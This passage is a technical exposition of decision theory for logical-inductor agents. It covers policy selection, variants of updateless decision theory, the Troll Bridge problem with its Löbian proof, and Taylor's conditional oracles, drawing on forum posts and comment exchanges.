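3. It runs the inductor on to day $n$, gives the prices $\mathbb{P}_n$ to the chosen policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

In symbols, the policy it picks when it isn't exploring is

$$\text{best}_n = \underset{p \,\in\, \Pi_n}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and policy}(x) = p\big).$$

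The formula uses an unspecified round $x$ because $n$ may be so large that the early market doesn't yet trade sentences that mention it. Suppose $f(n)$ is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, rounded down. Then every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has an $m$ of 20, and the inductor on day 20 evaluates each policy by how it would do on some round in that range. This should do little harm, because the chosen policy can use sentences about the actual round later. To ensure that the early market assigns good probabilities to the sentences it needs, abramdemski assumes that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit the market, whereas the usual criterion covers only polynomial-time traders.

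The agent still learns, because the policy receives all of the inductor's prices on day $n$ and the early state determines only how to use them. One policy on the list could be LIEDT's own rule, which compares the expected utility of each action. Another could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if the prices make it likely that the other player will cooperate. A policy could also ignore the prices and do all its own computation, in which case the early state would in effect be writing a new agent. abramdemski sets no limit on running time to prevent this, but observes that the interesting policies in known problems are short and leave most of the computation to $\mathbb{P}_n$.

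The early state can't foresee which rounds will be exploratory, but a predictor that runs the inductor well past day $f(n)$ can. The predictor can therefore react to an exploratory policy, and the agent can learn from the reaction. LIEDT doesn't get this evidence when the predictor can't foresee its exploratory steps.

The list of policies must grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose it holds a thousand policies, each worth 0.5, and the early estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will then be nearly 0.6. If the list keeps growing too fast, the agent may always choose a policy it overrates, even though the estimate for each particular policy eventually becomes accurate.

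If the list of policies grows more slowly, a trader can correct the error. Suppose the chosen policies are consistently worth $\delta$ less than their estimates. A trader can't tell exactly which policy will be chosen, because its orders must vary continuously with prices. But it can find all the policies whose estimates are less than $\delta$ below the highest and bet that the whole group is overrated. The list must be short enough for the trader to do this in the time it has. abramdemski thinks it quite likely that some rate of growth works, but did not calculate one.

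### What the early state chooses

The results for particular problems are informal arguments about the limit, and the agent may take an enormous number of rounds to behave as they describe. If an inductor needed 100 days to form useful beliefs and $f(n)$ were the base-2 logarithm, the agent would start choosing well at about round $10^{30}$.

In five-and-ten, the agent learns to take 10. It tries policies that take 10 when it explores, so no rich trader can keep the estimated value of those policies low forever.

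In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the agent pays if the inductor hasn't determined the coin's result by day $f(n)$. The early state gives each result a probability of about ½, so paying has an expected value 450 dollars higher than refusing. The later state assigns tails a probability near 1, but its prices are only inputs to the policy already chosen, which pays. The same reasoning solves Garrabrant's version for any $f(n)$ below $n$. The early state can't predict the bit, so it compares the policies by their average values and selects the one worth 0.0575.

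In Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor runs the inductor only to day $g(n)$, a policy-selection agent one-boxes if $f(n)$ is sufficiently small compared with $g(n)$. The early state then chooses a policy without knowing the forecast, and the predictor can compute which policy it chose. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is to one-box every time.

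If the predictor instead fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent can earn more than by always one-boxing. It can one-box with a probability just above 95 per cent and take both boxes the rest of the time. With 1,000 dollars in the small box, the average gain is about 50 dollars. The agent can randomize using a self-referential sentence, as LIEDT does for exploration.

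abramdemski regards this as recovering what asymptotic decision theory was meant to achieve. Seen from outside, a decision problem is a function into which one can put different agents. An agent inside the problem doesn't see such a function, because the facts about the predictor are simply part of its world. Asymptotic decision theory supplied the function in the form of an embedder. Policy selection needs only ordinary conditional expectations, because the early state is ignorant enough to treat the forecast as depending on the policy. Each amount of computing power gives a different version of the function, and on this view none of them is the uniquely correct one.

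The *planting flowers* problem is like Newcomb's problem, except that the prediction determines whether the agent exists rather than whether a box is full. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Suppose the agent gains 10 units of utility from existing and loses 1 by planting. An agent that already knows it exists would get 9 by planting and 10 by not planting, so it wouldn't plant, and the creator never runs it. With policy selection, the agent plants because a policy of planting yields 9 and a policy of not planting yields 0, provided the early state of the inductor hasn't yet determined whether the creator ran the code.

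Whether any $f$ is slow enough depends on how one formalizes the problem. If the utility function also covers the worlds in which the creator doesn't run the agent, the case is just like Agent Simulates Predictor. But a designer might reasonably put axioms about the agent, or its sensory data, on the deductive list from the start. The agent could then infer its own existence before choosing a policy, and would have no reason to plant.

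In XOR blackmail, the agent uses the early state to choose its response before the letter reaches the deductive list, so it refuses to pay. The design probably fails on Troll Bridge, where the environment reacts to exploration.

### Cooperation as a conjecture

For a prisoner's dilemma between two policy-selection agents, abramdemski suggests only that both might plausibly adopt the policy of NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player.

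The payoffs used earlier (0.6 each for cooperating, 0.2 each for defecting, 1 for defecting alone) show the attraction. Against an opponent that cooperates exactly as often as the agent does, an agent that cooperates with probability $q$ earns

$$0.2 + 0.6q - 0.2q^2,$$

which is highest when it always cooperates. LIEDT ignores this, but an early state that chooses a policy can take it into account. NicerBot's small addition matters because any shared probability, including zero, would be stable if both players only copied each other.

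Two NicerBots aren't in equilibrium, though. If one always cooperates with a probability five percentage points higher than the other's, the other can cooperate only 95 per cent of the time and the first will still be certain to cooperate. This earns the other player 0.62 instead of 0.60. abramdemski suggests that the players might stay near NicerBot without settling on it.

Other outcomes are possible because a policy can use any price in the market, including prices for sentences unrelated to the game. Two players could use the price of such a sentence as a shared signal, as drivers use a traffic light. The result might resemble a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player does best by following the signal. The outcome could also change greatly if the two agents used different functions $f$. Nobody had analysed these games when the design appeared.

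### How early the choice should come

abramdemski calls policy selection "a dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on choosing $f$. If the early state comes too soon, its beliefs may be erratic. If it comes too late, it already knows the digit or the forecast, and the agent behaves like LIEDT.

A slower $f$ lets the agent pay in counterfactual mugging when the coin is easier to compute, but it also makes the agent take seriously other possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. abramdemski considers this a real trade-off and not a defect of the formula. An agent that acts for the sake of a world in which an easy sum came out differently must also care about some very strange worlds.

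No single $f$ suits every series of coins. Let $h(n)$ be the day the inductor works out the coin for round $n$. The agent pays only if $f(n)$ is below $h(n)$. If the coins get harder without limit, some $f$ grows slowly enough for that series. But for any given $f$, Omega could use coins that the inductor works out on day $f(n)$, and the agent would refuse every time. If Omega used the same digit of π on every round, any $f$ that keeps growing would eventually pass the day the inductor computes that digit, and the agent would stop paying.

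Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, proposed that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond, and suggested that it could also commit to ignoring the coin. abramdemski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. Ignoring the coin would work as a special case, but not all information divides into facts to use and facts to ignore. The agent has to decide how to respond to each fact, which means choosing a policy.

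Richard Ngo later asked whether the agent could repeat this step. The agent would use the inductor's beliefs on day $f(f(n))$ to choose how to use its beliefs on day $f(n)$, and then use those to choose how to use its beliefs on day $n$. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm and $n$ is 1,048,576, the first choice would use the beliefs of day 4 and the second those of day 20.

abramdemski replied that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that updates on too little could hand control to beings that people don't think exist, because its early beliefs still leave room for them. An agent that updates on too much could miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does in distant parts of a multiverse.

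Martín Soto, who worked with him on the question, added that extra levels help in some cases. They give more protection against learning something harmful, but they also leave the first decision to an even earlier and less reliable state. Soto thinks the problem has no fully general solution, because to know which state has learned enough but not too much, the agent must either have thought about everything already or have been lucky in its starting beliefs. He concludes that researchers should study the beliefs people actually start from and the situations agents actually meet, rather than expect a theorem that covers every case.

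The argument about $h(n)$ supports Soto on the question of a universal $f$, but it leaves open whether some $f$ works well in most of the situations an agent is likely to face.

### Two agents that both want to decide first

An early choice is also risky when the other player is making one. abramdemski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) argues that this is a flaw in the spirit of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), and not just in its details. The theory exists in several versions:

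- UDT 1.0 takes the action that looks best from the prior, given what the agent has observed.
- UDT 1.1 uses the prior to choose a whole policy, which lets the agent coordinate its responses to different observations.
- UDT 2 represents policies as programs and decides for itself how long to think before choosing one.

Policy selection resembles UDT 2 with a fixed thinking time. The difference is small, because its list of policies could include waiting, thinking for longer and then choosing again. This would solve the problem of bad early beliefs if the early state could accurately estimate how bad its beliefs were, but a logical inductor doesn't guarantee such estimates at short running times.

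In chicken, a two-player game, suppose one driver commits to going straight and the other works this out before choosing. The second driver swerves and gets 0.8, and the first gets 1. If an early state assigns more than an 80 per cent probability to the other driver swerving, its best policy is to go straight whatever it learns later. Two agents with such beliefs crash. A driver that waits to learn the other's choice never crashes, but it gets only 0.8 against anyone who has committed to going straight.

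Each of two updateless agents wants to fix its policy before the other does, and also to know how the other will respond to it. abramdemski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents have less time to think and a harder choice to make, because there are many more policies than actions. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are over a million policies.

In the comments, one participant defended an agent that thinks for as long as it likes and swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another asked how a human should play against such an agent if it could simulate the human's decision, and said they would go straight because the agent would foresee this and swerve. The defender accepted that an opponent can win this way if they assume that the agent's proof system is consistent. A weaker player can therefore benefit from being easy to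 predict.

abramdemski thinks that players need to learn about one another in order to coordinate, through repeated games that they either play or imagine. An updateless agent cuts itself off from this learning. When only one agent is involved, its different possible selves can all reason from the same prior. Two agents that set aside everything they have learned have no reason to end up with the same beliefs. But learning doesn't guarantee a good result either, since repeated games have a huge number of equilibria and some of them are bad for everyone.

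The forum user cousin_it replied that no player can be best in every game, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. abramdemski agreed that there may be no best strategy, but wanted a theory that, unlike UDT, treats reasoning about other players as an ordinary case of reasoning about the world.

A possible compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on the results of calculations. abramdemski leans toward this in the 2019 post, but is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. An agent that followed the compromise would still pay in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, but it would lose some of policy selection's other successes. It would refuse to pay if a digit of π replaced the coin, and it would two-box in Agent Simulates Predictor because the forecast is the result of a calculation.

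### A different early state for each effect

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) addresses the problem for agents with limited computing power. One difficulty is the number of policies. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations can be in any of 1,023 situations before the last observation arrives. With two actions available in each situation, it has $2^{1023}$ policies to compare. UDT1.01 therefore returns to choosing one action at a time, as in UDT 1.0, and gives up the guarantee that choices in different situations are coordinated as well as possible.

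There is also a general reason to choose late. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent will soon learn which is which. Choosing now is worth ½ on average and choosing later is worth 1. More generally, if $V_a$ is the value that the agent will later assign to action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\max_a V_a\big) \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}(V_a).$$

The left side is what the agent expects from waiting. The right side is what it expects from choosing now, if its current estimate of each action's value matches the estimate it expects to have later. A logical inductor satisfies this condition in the limit, under suitable assumptions. But the argument also assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than taking it later. That assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but can't predict a later choice, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

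Diffractor replaces the single function $f$ with a choice of beliefs that depends on the kind of effect an action has. For ordinary effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects that come from a prediction of its action, it uses the beliefs it had before it saw the result of the prediction. For effects on a case that didn't happen, it uses its beliefs from the latest state in which it didn't yet know which case would happen. In counterfactual mugging, this is the last state before the inductor worked out the digit, which is the most informed state in which the agent still has a reason to pay.

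These past beliefs only count in favor of an action, and the action's ordinary effects can outweigh them if those effects turn out to be much more important than the earlier state expected. For example, an agent that has in effect promised to pay 100 dollars would break the promise if it now needed the money to save a life.

The rule is more specific than $f(n)$ about how early the choice should come, but it relies on early states having sensible beliefs about how their later choices affect other cases. Diffractor developed a way for a logical inductor to hold beliefs about a very large number of possibilities without listing them all, but says this was not quite enough to run UDT1.01 on a logical inductor.

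## Troll Bridge and environments that react to exploration

Every design so far that explores relies on exploration to show what an action is worth. In *Troll Bridge*, the environment punishes exploration itself. An agent can cross a bridge or stay on its own side. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. If $S_n$ is the sentence that marks exploratory steps, the utility is

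$$U_n = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the agent stays} \\ 1 & \text{if it crosses and } S_n \text{ is false} \\ 0 & \text{if it crosses and } S_n \text{ is true.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that crosses deliberately is therefore always safe. Sam Eisenstat found most of the results about this problem, and abramdemski wrote many of them up.

### A bad first impression

Suppose LIEDT initially expects less than ½ from crossing. It stays whenever it deliberates, so it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time it crosses. The inductor learns from these rounds that crossing brings 0, so the agent never has a reason to cross deliberately. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, its average payoff is 0.495.

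If LIEDT instead starts out expecting more than ½ from crossing, it crosses deliberately on 98 per cent of rounds and as exploration on another 1 per cent. About 99 per cent of its crossings succeed, so this expectation also lasts, and its average payoff is 0.985. On this simple analysis, the outcome depends only on the agent's starting beliefs.

LICDT doesn't have even this chance. It judges crossing by the results of its exploratory crossings, which always end in an explosion, so it learns to stay regardless of its initial beliefs.

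### Löb's theorem

A second argument, which uses Löb's theorem, suggests that LIEDT eventually stops crossing even if it starts out optimistic. By this theorem, for any sentence $L$, if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if $L$ is provable, then $L$ is true", then it can prove $L$.

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if $L$ is provable, then $L$ is true" only for sentences $L$ that it can prove anyway. If $L$ is "0 = 1", this statement means that the system is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either.

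The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $\Psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $L$". If $\Psi$ is provable, the system can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove $L$. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $L$ is provable". The theorem assumes that the system can also prove "if $L$ is provable, then $L$". The system can therefore prove "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $L$", which is equivalent to $\Psi$. So $\Psi$ is provable, and therefore $L$ is too.

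### The proof that crossing is bad

For Troll Bridge, let $L$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses on round $n$, its utility is 0". abramdemski sketches the argument for policy selection, and for LIEDT it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $L$ is provable, and that the proof is on the deductive list when the agent chooses.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so either because it is exploring or because crossing has the higher conditional expectation.
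3. Since $L$ is proved, the price of "the agent crosses and gets more than 0" is close to zero. The price of crossing is not, because the agent explores. The expected utility conditional on crossing is therefore close to 0, which is less than the ½ from staying.
4. So the agent must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is 0.
5. This shows that if $L$ is provable, then $L$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $L$ is provable.

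Once the proof reaches the deductive list, the agent stops crossing deliberately. $L$ is then true, because the only crossings left are exploratory.

abramdemski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge* describes how this would look from outside. The agent might cross successfully for a long time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Then one day it finds the proof and never deliberately crosses again.

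The third step needs the inductor's prices to be nearly consistent with what it has proved, which is guaranteed only for sufficiently large $n$. According to the sketch, the inductor can determine whether $n$ is large enough by checking its own prices. When abramdemski published the sketch in 2017, he said he had not checked it in detail. Paul Christiano said he didn't believe the argument, and suggested working out what happens when a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. abramdemski replied that if the inductor's belief jumps to 100 per cent as soon as it proves something, that trader is eliminated immediately. He expected much the same if the inductor comes to believe proofs quickly rather than immediately. *Troll Bridge* repeats the claim about LIEDT but omits the proof.

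### Why policy selection only delays the failure

In policy selection, the agent uses the inductor's state on day $f(n)$ to choose its policy for round $n$, and the troll reacts when the agent picks a policy at random. A slow-growing $f$ seems to help, because the inductor has not yet found the proof on an early enough day. If it finds the proof on day 200 and $f$ is the base-2 logarithm, the agent can keep crossing until about round $10^{60}$.

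But abramdemski points out that any $f$ that keeps growing eventually reaches the proof. In counterfactual mugging, the coins can get harder from round to round, so an $f$ that grows slowly enough may never reach them. The argument about the bridge does not get harder, because it is the same on every sufficiently large round. If $f$ stopped growing, the agent could avoid the proof, but it would have to choose all its policies with the same crude beliefs.

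### When the troll reacts to inconsistent arithmetic

The proof is easier to check when the agent chooses by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and an explosion is worth -10. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays if it finds no proof in favour of crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This corresponds to punishing exploration, because a proof-based agent acts on its chicken rule only if its proof system is inconsistent.

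Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, and crosses anyway. Its program crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings 10 or 0. The two proofs give crossing different utilities, so Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent doesn't cross. It can also prove that the agent does cross, by checking that the agent found its proof in favour of crossing. Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing brings −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

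*Troll Bridge* presents this version with the two suppositions in the opposite order, so it applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order given here avoids this problem.

Another objection was that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. An agent that crosses by default could cross without having proved anything good about crossing. The post's answer is to change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. In general, the troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason", and one has to specify what counts as dumb for each kind of agent.

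### Whether the agent is making a mistake

A proof-based agent's refusal to cross is unsurprising, because the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. *Troll Bridge* criticizes the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not its refusal. That certainty treats the consistency of arithmetic as if it depended on whether the agent crosses.

The post compares this to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency would lead the agent to cross and the troll to destroy the bridge, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In both cases, the agent evaluates an action by adding "I do this" to what it knows, as if it had observed itself acting.

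The forum user Gurkenglas thought the agent's reasoning against crossing was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, abramdemski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The move looks bad only because the player assumes that whoever makes it will play badly afterwards.

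After a long exchange, abramdemski conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, because it cannot take a calculated risk, but he did not concede this for an agent that uses probabilities.

Such an agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Much the same proof works here, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It then refuses to cross, however small the penalty. If an explosion lost it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gained it 10, crossing would be worthwhile even if the chance of safety were about one in ten million, but the agent would still refuse. It has no good reason to be certain of an explosion, so this looks like a real mistake.

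Several commenters hoped that an agent with limited reasoning could cross because it thought the odds were good. abramdemski replied that once an uncertain agent finds the proof, its uncertainty disappears. One commenter objected that an agent might not have found the proof yet, and that Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to a system that can search only a limited number of proofs. abramdemski referred him to Andrew Critch's work on a version of the theorem for bounded searches, which needs extra assumptions.

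Reasoning with probabilities helps with another difficulty that Löb's theorem causes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies when agents keep their properties over time, describes the theorem as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. In Troll Bridge, switching to probabilities is not enough by itself, because the proof changes the probabilities.

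### Whether the problem is fair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge shows little about any particular design, because a troll can exploit almost any method of exploring. Some learning programs occasionally choose at random, so the troll can blow up the bridge when they do. Others add a bonus to the estimated value of an action they know little about, so the troll can do the same when the bonus for crossing is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual". The essay compares exploration to a randomized trial and says nobody should expect optimal results where the environment undermines the trial.

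The essay allowed one possible exception, *Thompson sampling*, in which a program picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and then takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter pointed out that this also involves randomness. The essay's author agreed that a troll could react whenever such a program crossed the bridge even though crossing was not its highest-ranked action.

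A simple learning program may stop crossing the bridge because of a bad first impression. If it had started out optimistic, it would have kept crossing, so its failure depends on its starting beliefs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats that case as unfortunate but less serious than a genuine Troll Bridge. It counts a case as genuine only if the agent would refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and it still seems that the agent could have crossed safely.

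A troll that also punished any crossing not backed by a record of successful crossings would meet the first requirement for simple learning programs. But no program could then build up such a record, so none could cross safely, and refusing would not be a mistake. In the version with Löb's theorem, an optimistic agent is free to cross and refuses only because of its own proof. If the sketch for inductors is correct, calling the problem unfair doesn't explain away this refusal.

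If the agent never explored, the troll would have nothing to punish, but the false bets and spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem would return.

### An inductor with limited bets

The 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* takes up Christiano's suggestion and examines what a rich trader could do. It concludes that an inductor probably fails if it raises a sentence's price to 1 as soon as the sentence is proved. The standard inductor also seems to fail, because of a loophole in how it limits traders' budgets.

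The standard construction scales down a trader's orders only if the trader might lose more than its budget. Buying a proved sentence can't lose money, so a trader may order any number of shares in it. If a proof appeared that crossing brings 0, a trader with almost no money could bet enough on the proved sentence to outweigh a rich trader whose bets favored crossing. The agent would then believe the proof, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

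The same loophole affects the five-and-ten problem. If a rich trader keeps betting that taking the 10 dollars would be a disaster, a small trader can wait for a proof that this action brings 10 dollars and then outbid the rich trader. According to the post, this invalidates an earlier argument that different inductors may settle on different actions in this problem. The post suggests that the order in which proofs appear may determine which action an inductor settles on.

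To get the agent to cross the bridge, the post limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on the trader's wealth. It then gives one trader, the *enforcer*, a large starting fortune to bet on safe crossings. The enforcer buys whenever the relevant contracts cost less than 51 cents, and would spend its whole fortune to stop them falling below 50.5 cents. As long as it can afford this, crossing has an expected utility of at least 0.505, slightly more than the ½ from staying, so the agent crosses.

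The enforcer should be able to afford its bets, because they make money on average. When $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent, about 99 per cent of crossings succeed, so a contract that pays 1 dollar for a safe crossing is worth about 99 cents. Traders who sell it for 51 cents lose an average of about 48 cents per contract. They can stop the agent from crossing only if they become rich enough to outbid the enforcer despite these losses.

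The limit also blocks the Löbian proof that crossing is bad. Even if such a proof existed, the agent might not believe its conclusion, because traders couldn't bet enough to overcome the enforcer. We therefore can't show that the existence of a proof would imply that crossing is bad, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

The result depends on an unproved conjecture that gamblers who keep making losing bets against a sufficiently rich opponent will almost certainly never match the opponent's wealth. It also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the inductor more readily than news of safe crossings. Showing the inductor its utility immediately after each round satisfies this assumption.

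Strictly speaking, the modified algorithm is not a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on proved sentences. *Passing Troll Bridge* claims that all the theorems in the original paper still hold, since the traders in those proofs can keep their bets small, but it calls the solution "horribly hacky". The designer must also give the money to a trader that favours crossing, and so must already know that crossing is a good idea.

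*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raises a more general objection to this kind of answer. The agent crosses only because its beliefs are loosely tied to proofs. Tying them more tightly would improve the beliefs, since traders would get less free money, but it would make the decision worse. There is no independent reason to loosen the tie in just this case.

### Two kinds of expectation

Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, meaning any theory that judges actions by counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones. Such an agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still give crossing a high counterfactual value, so the proof wouldn't stop it from crossing. But if the two expectations differ, the agent is vulnerable to the Dutch book described earlier, and Eisenstat came to accept the Dutch book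 argument.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes keeping the two expectations separate but having them agree in real situations. In the version where an explosion is worth −10, suppose that both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Applying Löb's theorem requires supposing that crossing provably brings −10. That supposition lowers the conditional expectation to −10, but the counterfactual expectation need not change. The agent may therefore still cross because its counterfactual expectation is 10, and the troll would then leave the bridge alone. Since one can't conclude that crossing would bring −10, the argument fails and no such proof appears. Both expectations therefore remain at 10, and a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

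Someone could redesign the troll to blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. abramdemski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason evidentially, and evidential reasoners don't cross anyway. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would be correct.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a critic objected that an agent with these counterfactuals might have to ignore conclusive evidence that it was wrong. abramdemski accepted that the agent's counterfactuals would not have to follow what it could prove. He wanted them to match what happens when the agent acts, so an agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could expect to do so again.

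Nobody had built such an agent when he made the proposal in 2021. He suggested conditional contracts that the inductor trades directly, instead of assembling them from ordinary shares. With ordinary shares, a proof that crossing brings −10 makes "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless, so the expected payoff conditional on crossing must fall. A direct contract would pay according to the outcome if the agent crossed, and return the stake if it didn't. A trader that relied on the proof and bet against a good crossing would gain nothing if the agent didn't cross, and would lose money if it crossed safely.

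These contracts would break the rule that a conditional probability is the ratio of two ordinary probabilities. They would probably also require some exploration, so that the agent sometimes took each action. abramdemski thought this need not make the troll's argument work again, because the agent might also cross because of the contracts. He believed that somebody had worked out similar contracts for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct them. The earlier version probably did respond to proofs.

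## Conditional oracles and bounded inductive agents

LIEDT explores to get evidence about actions it doesn't normally take, but exploring hurts it in Troll Bridge. Two other frameworks do without a fixed exploration rate. In the conditional oracle framework, the agent consults an idealised device that compares conditional probabilities, including those about its own actions. A bounded inductive agent needs no probabilities and follows whichever advice leads to the promised rewards.

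### Oracles that predict their own users

An oracle answers questions that no program can settle. Requiring it to predict programs that can consult it leads to a contradiction, because such a program could ask what it is about to output and then output the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and neither answer is wrong.

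With such an oracle, a causal agent can model its whole environment as a program that may contain other agents. Game theory can then treat players as ordinary parts of the world instead of listing them separately, as the classical theory does.

No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some of them are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and the guess will eventually stop changing, though nobody can tell when it has. The paper also concedes that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

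### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An evidential agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can still fail the five-and-ten problem. If the agent is certain to take 5, its expected utility given that it takes 10 is a ratio of zero to zero, so the oracle may return any value. If that value is low, the agent takes 5, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

Jessica Taylor noticed that any chance of the agent taking 10, however small, prevents this bad outcome, because the conditional estimate is then exactly right. Her *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) bases a definition on this observation.

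Taylor starts with a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. A *conditional oracle* receives four of them, $m_1, n_1, m_2, n_2$, and reports whether

$$P(m_1 = 1 \mid n_1 = 1) > P(m_2 = 1 \mid n_2 = 1).$$

The programs may consult the oracle themselves, and the oracle is drawn from a probability distribution $Q$ over all conditional oracles. These probabilities therefore depend on $Q$, which is meant to give correct answers about itself.

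A distribution is *fully mixed* if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. An agent that lets the oracle choose its action then has some chance of taking each action, so every conditional probability it needs is well defined. But a fully mixed distribution usually gives some wrong answers. Taylor therefore uses two sequences of distributions. Every distribution in the first, $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, is fully mixed. In the second, $Q'_k$ gives the correct answers to questions about $Q_k$. If both sequences converge to the same distribution $Q$, then $Q$ is *reflective*. The full definition also allows averages of such limits, so that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists.

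Her agent asks which of two actions gives it the higher probability of success, and takes that one. In five-and-ten, taking 10 counts as success and taking 5 as failure. Suppose that under $Q_k$ the agent takes 5 with probability $1 - 1/k$. Its probability of success is 1 conditional on taking 10 and 0 conditional on taking 5, so with the correct answers in $Q'_k$ it always takes 10. As $k$ grows, $Q_k$ approaches an agent that always takes 5, while $Q'_k$ approaches one that always takes 10, so always taking 5 isn't reflective. The same reasoning applies to every fully mixed sequence, so the agent takes 10 under every reflective distribution.

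The agent never takes 5, even as an experiment. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* describes the agent as learning from an infinite sequence of other agents that explore less and less. The post connects this to Popper's axioms from the philosophy of probability, which treat conditional probability as basic and so allow conditioning on events of probability zero. Giving the untaken action an infinitesimal probability has roughly the same effect.

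A commenter on Taylor's post suggested the chicken rule, but Taylor replied that it doesn't suit these oracles. An agent that took an action exactly when the action's probability was zero would recreate the liar paradox, since neither zero nor any positive probability would be correct.

### Threats that nobody carries out

When an agent has three or more actions, Taylor splits it into a chain of choosers, each with two options. She soon found that this can fail. Suppose the first chooser either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which picks between payoffs of ½ and 1. The second chooser may settle on ½ forever because it expects the first to take 0 if the second picks 1.

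Some invented numbers show how the near-by distributions can support this:

| First chooser | Second chooser | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Picks ½ | 0.980 | ½ |
| Passes | Picks 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Takes 0 | Picks 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Takes 0 | Picks ½ | 0.010 | 0 |

When the second chooser picks 1, the average payoff is only 0.1, because the first chooser has taken 0 nine times out of ten. When it picks ½, the average is about 0.49. If the last three probabilities shrink to zero in proportion to one another, the estimates still favour ½. In the limit the first chooser always passes, but the outcome still depends on the possibility that it might not. Taylor thought that an oracle with more than two possible answers could repair the single-agent case. She considered the flaw serious for sequences of decisions and for games in which several agents want the same thing.

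### Newcomb's problem and games

Taylor's definitions imply that the agent one-boxes in the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program with the same oracle, though her post doesn't work through the problem. The predictor is correct whichever oracle is drawn, so under every fully mixed distribution the opaque box is full given one-boxing and empty given two-boxing.

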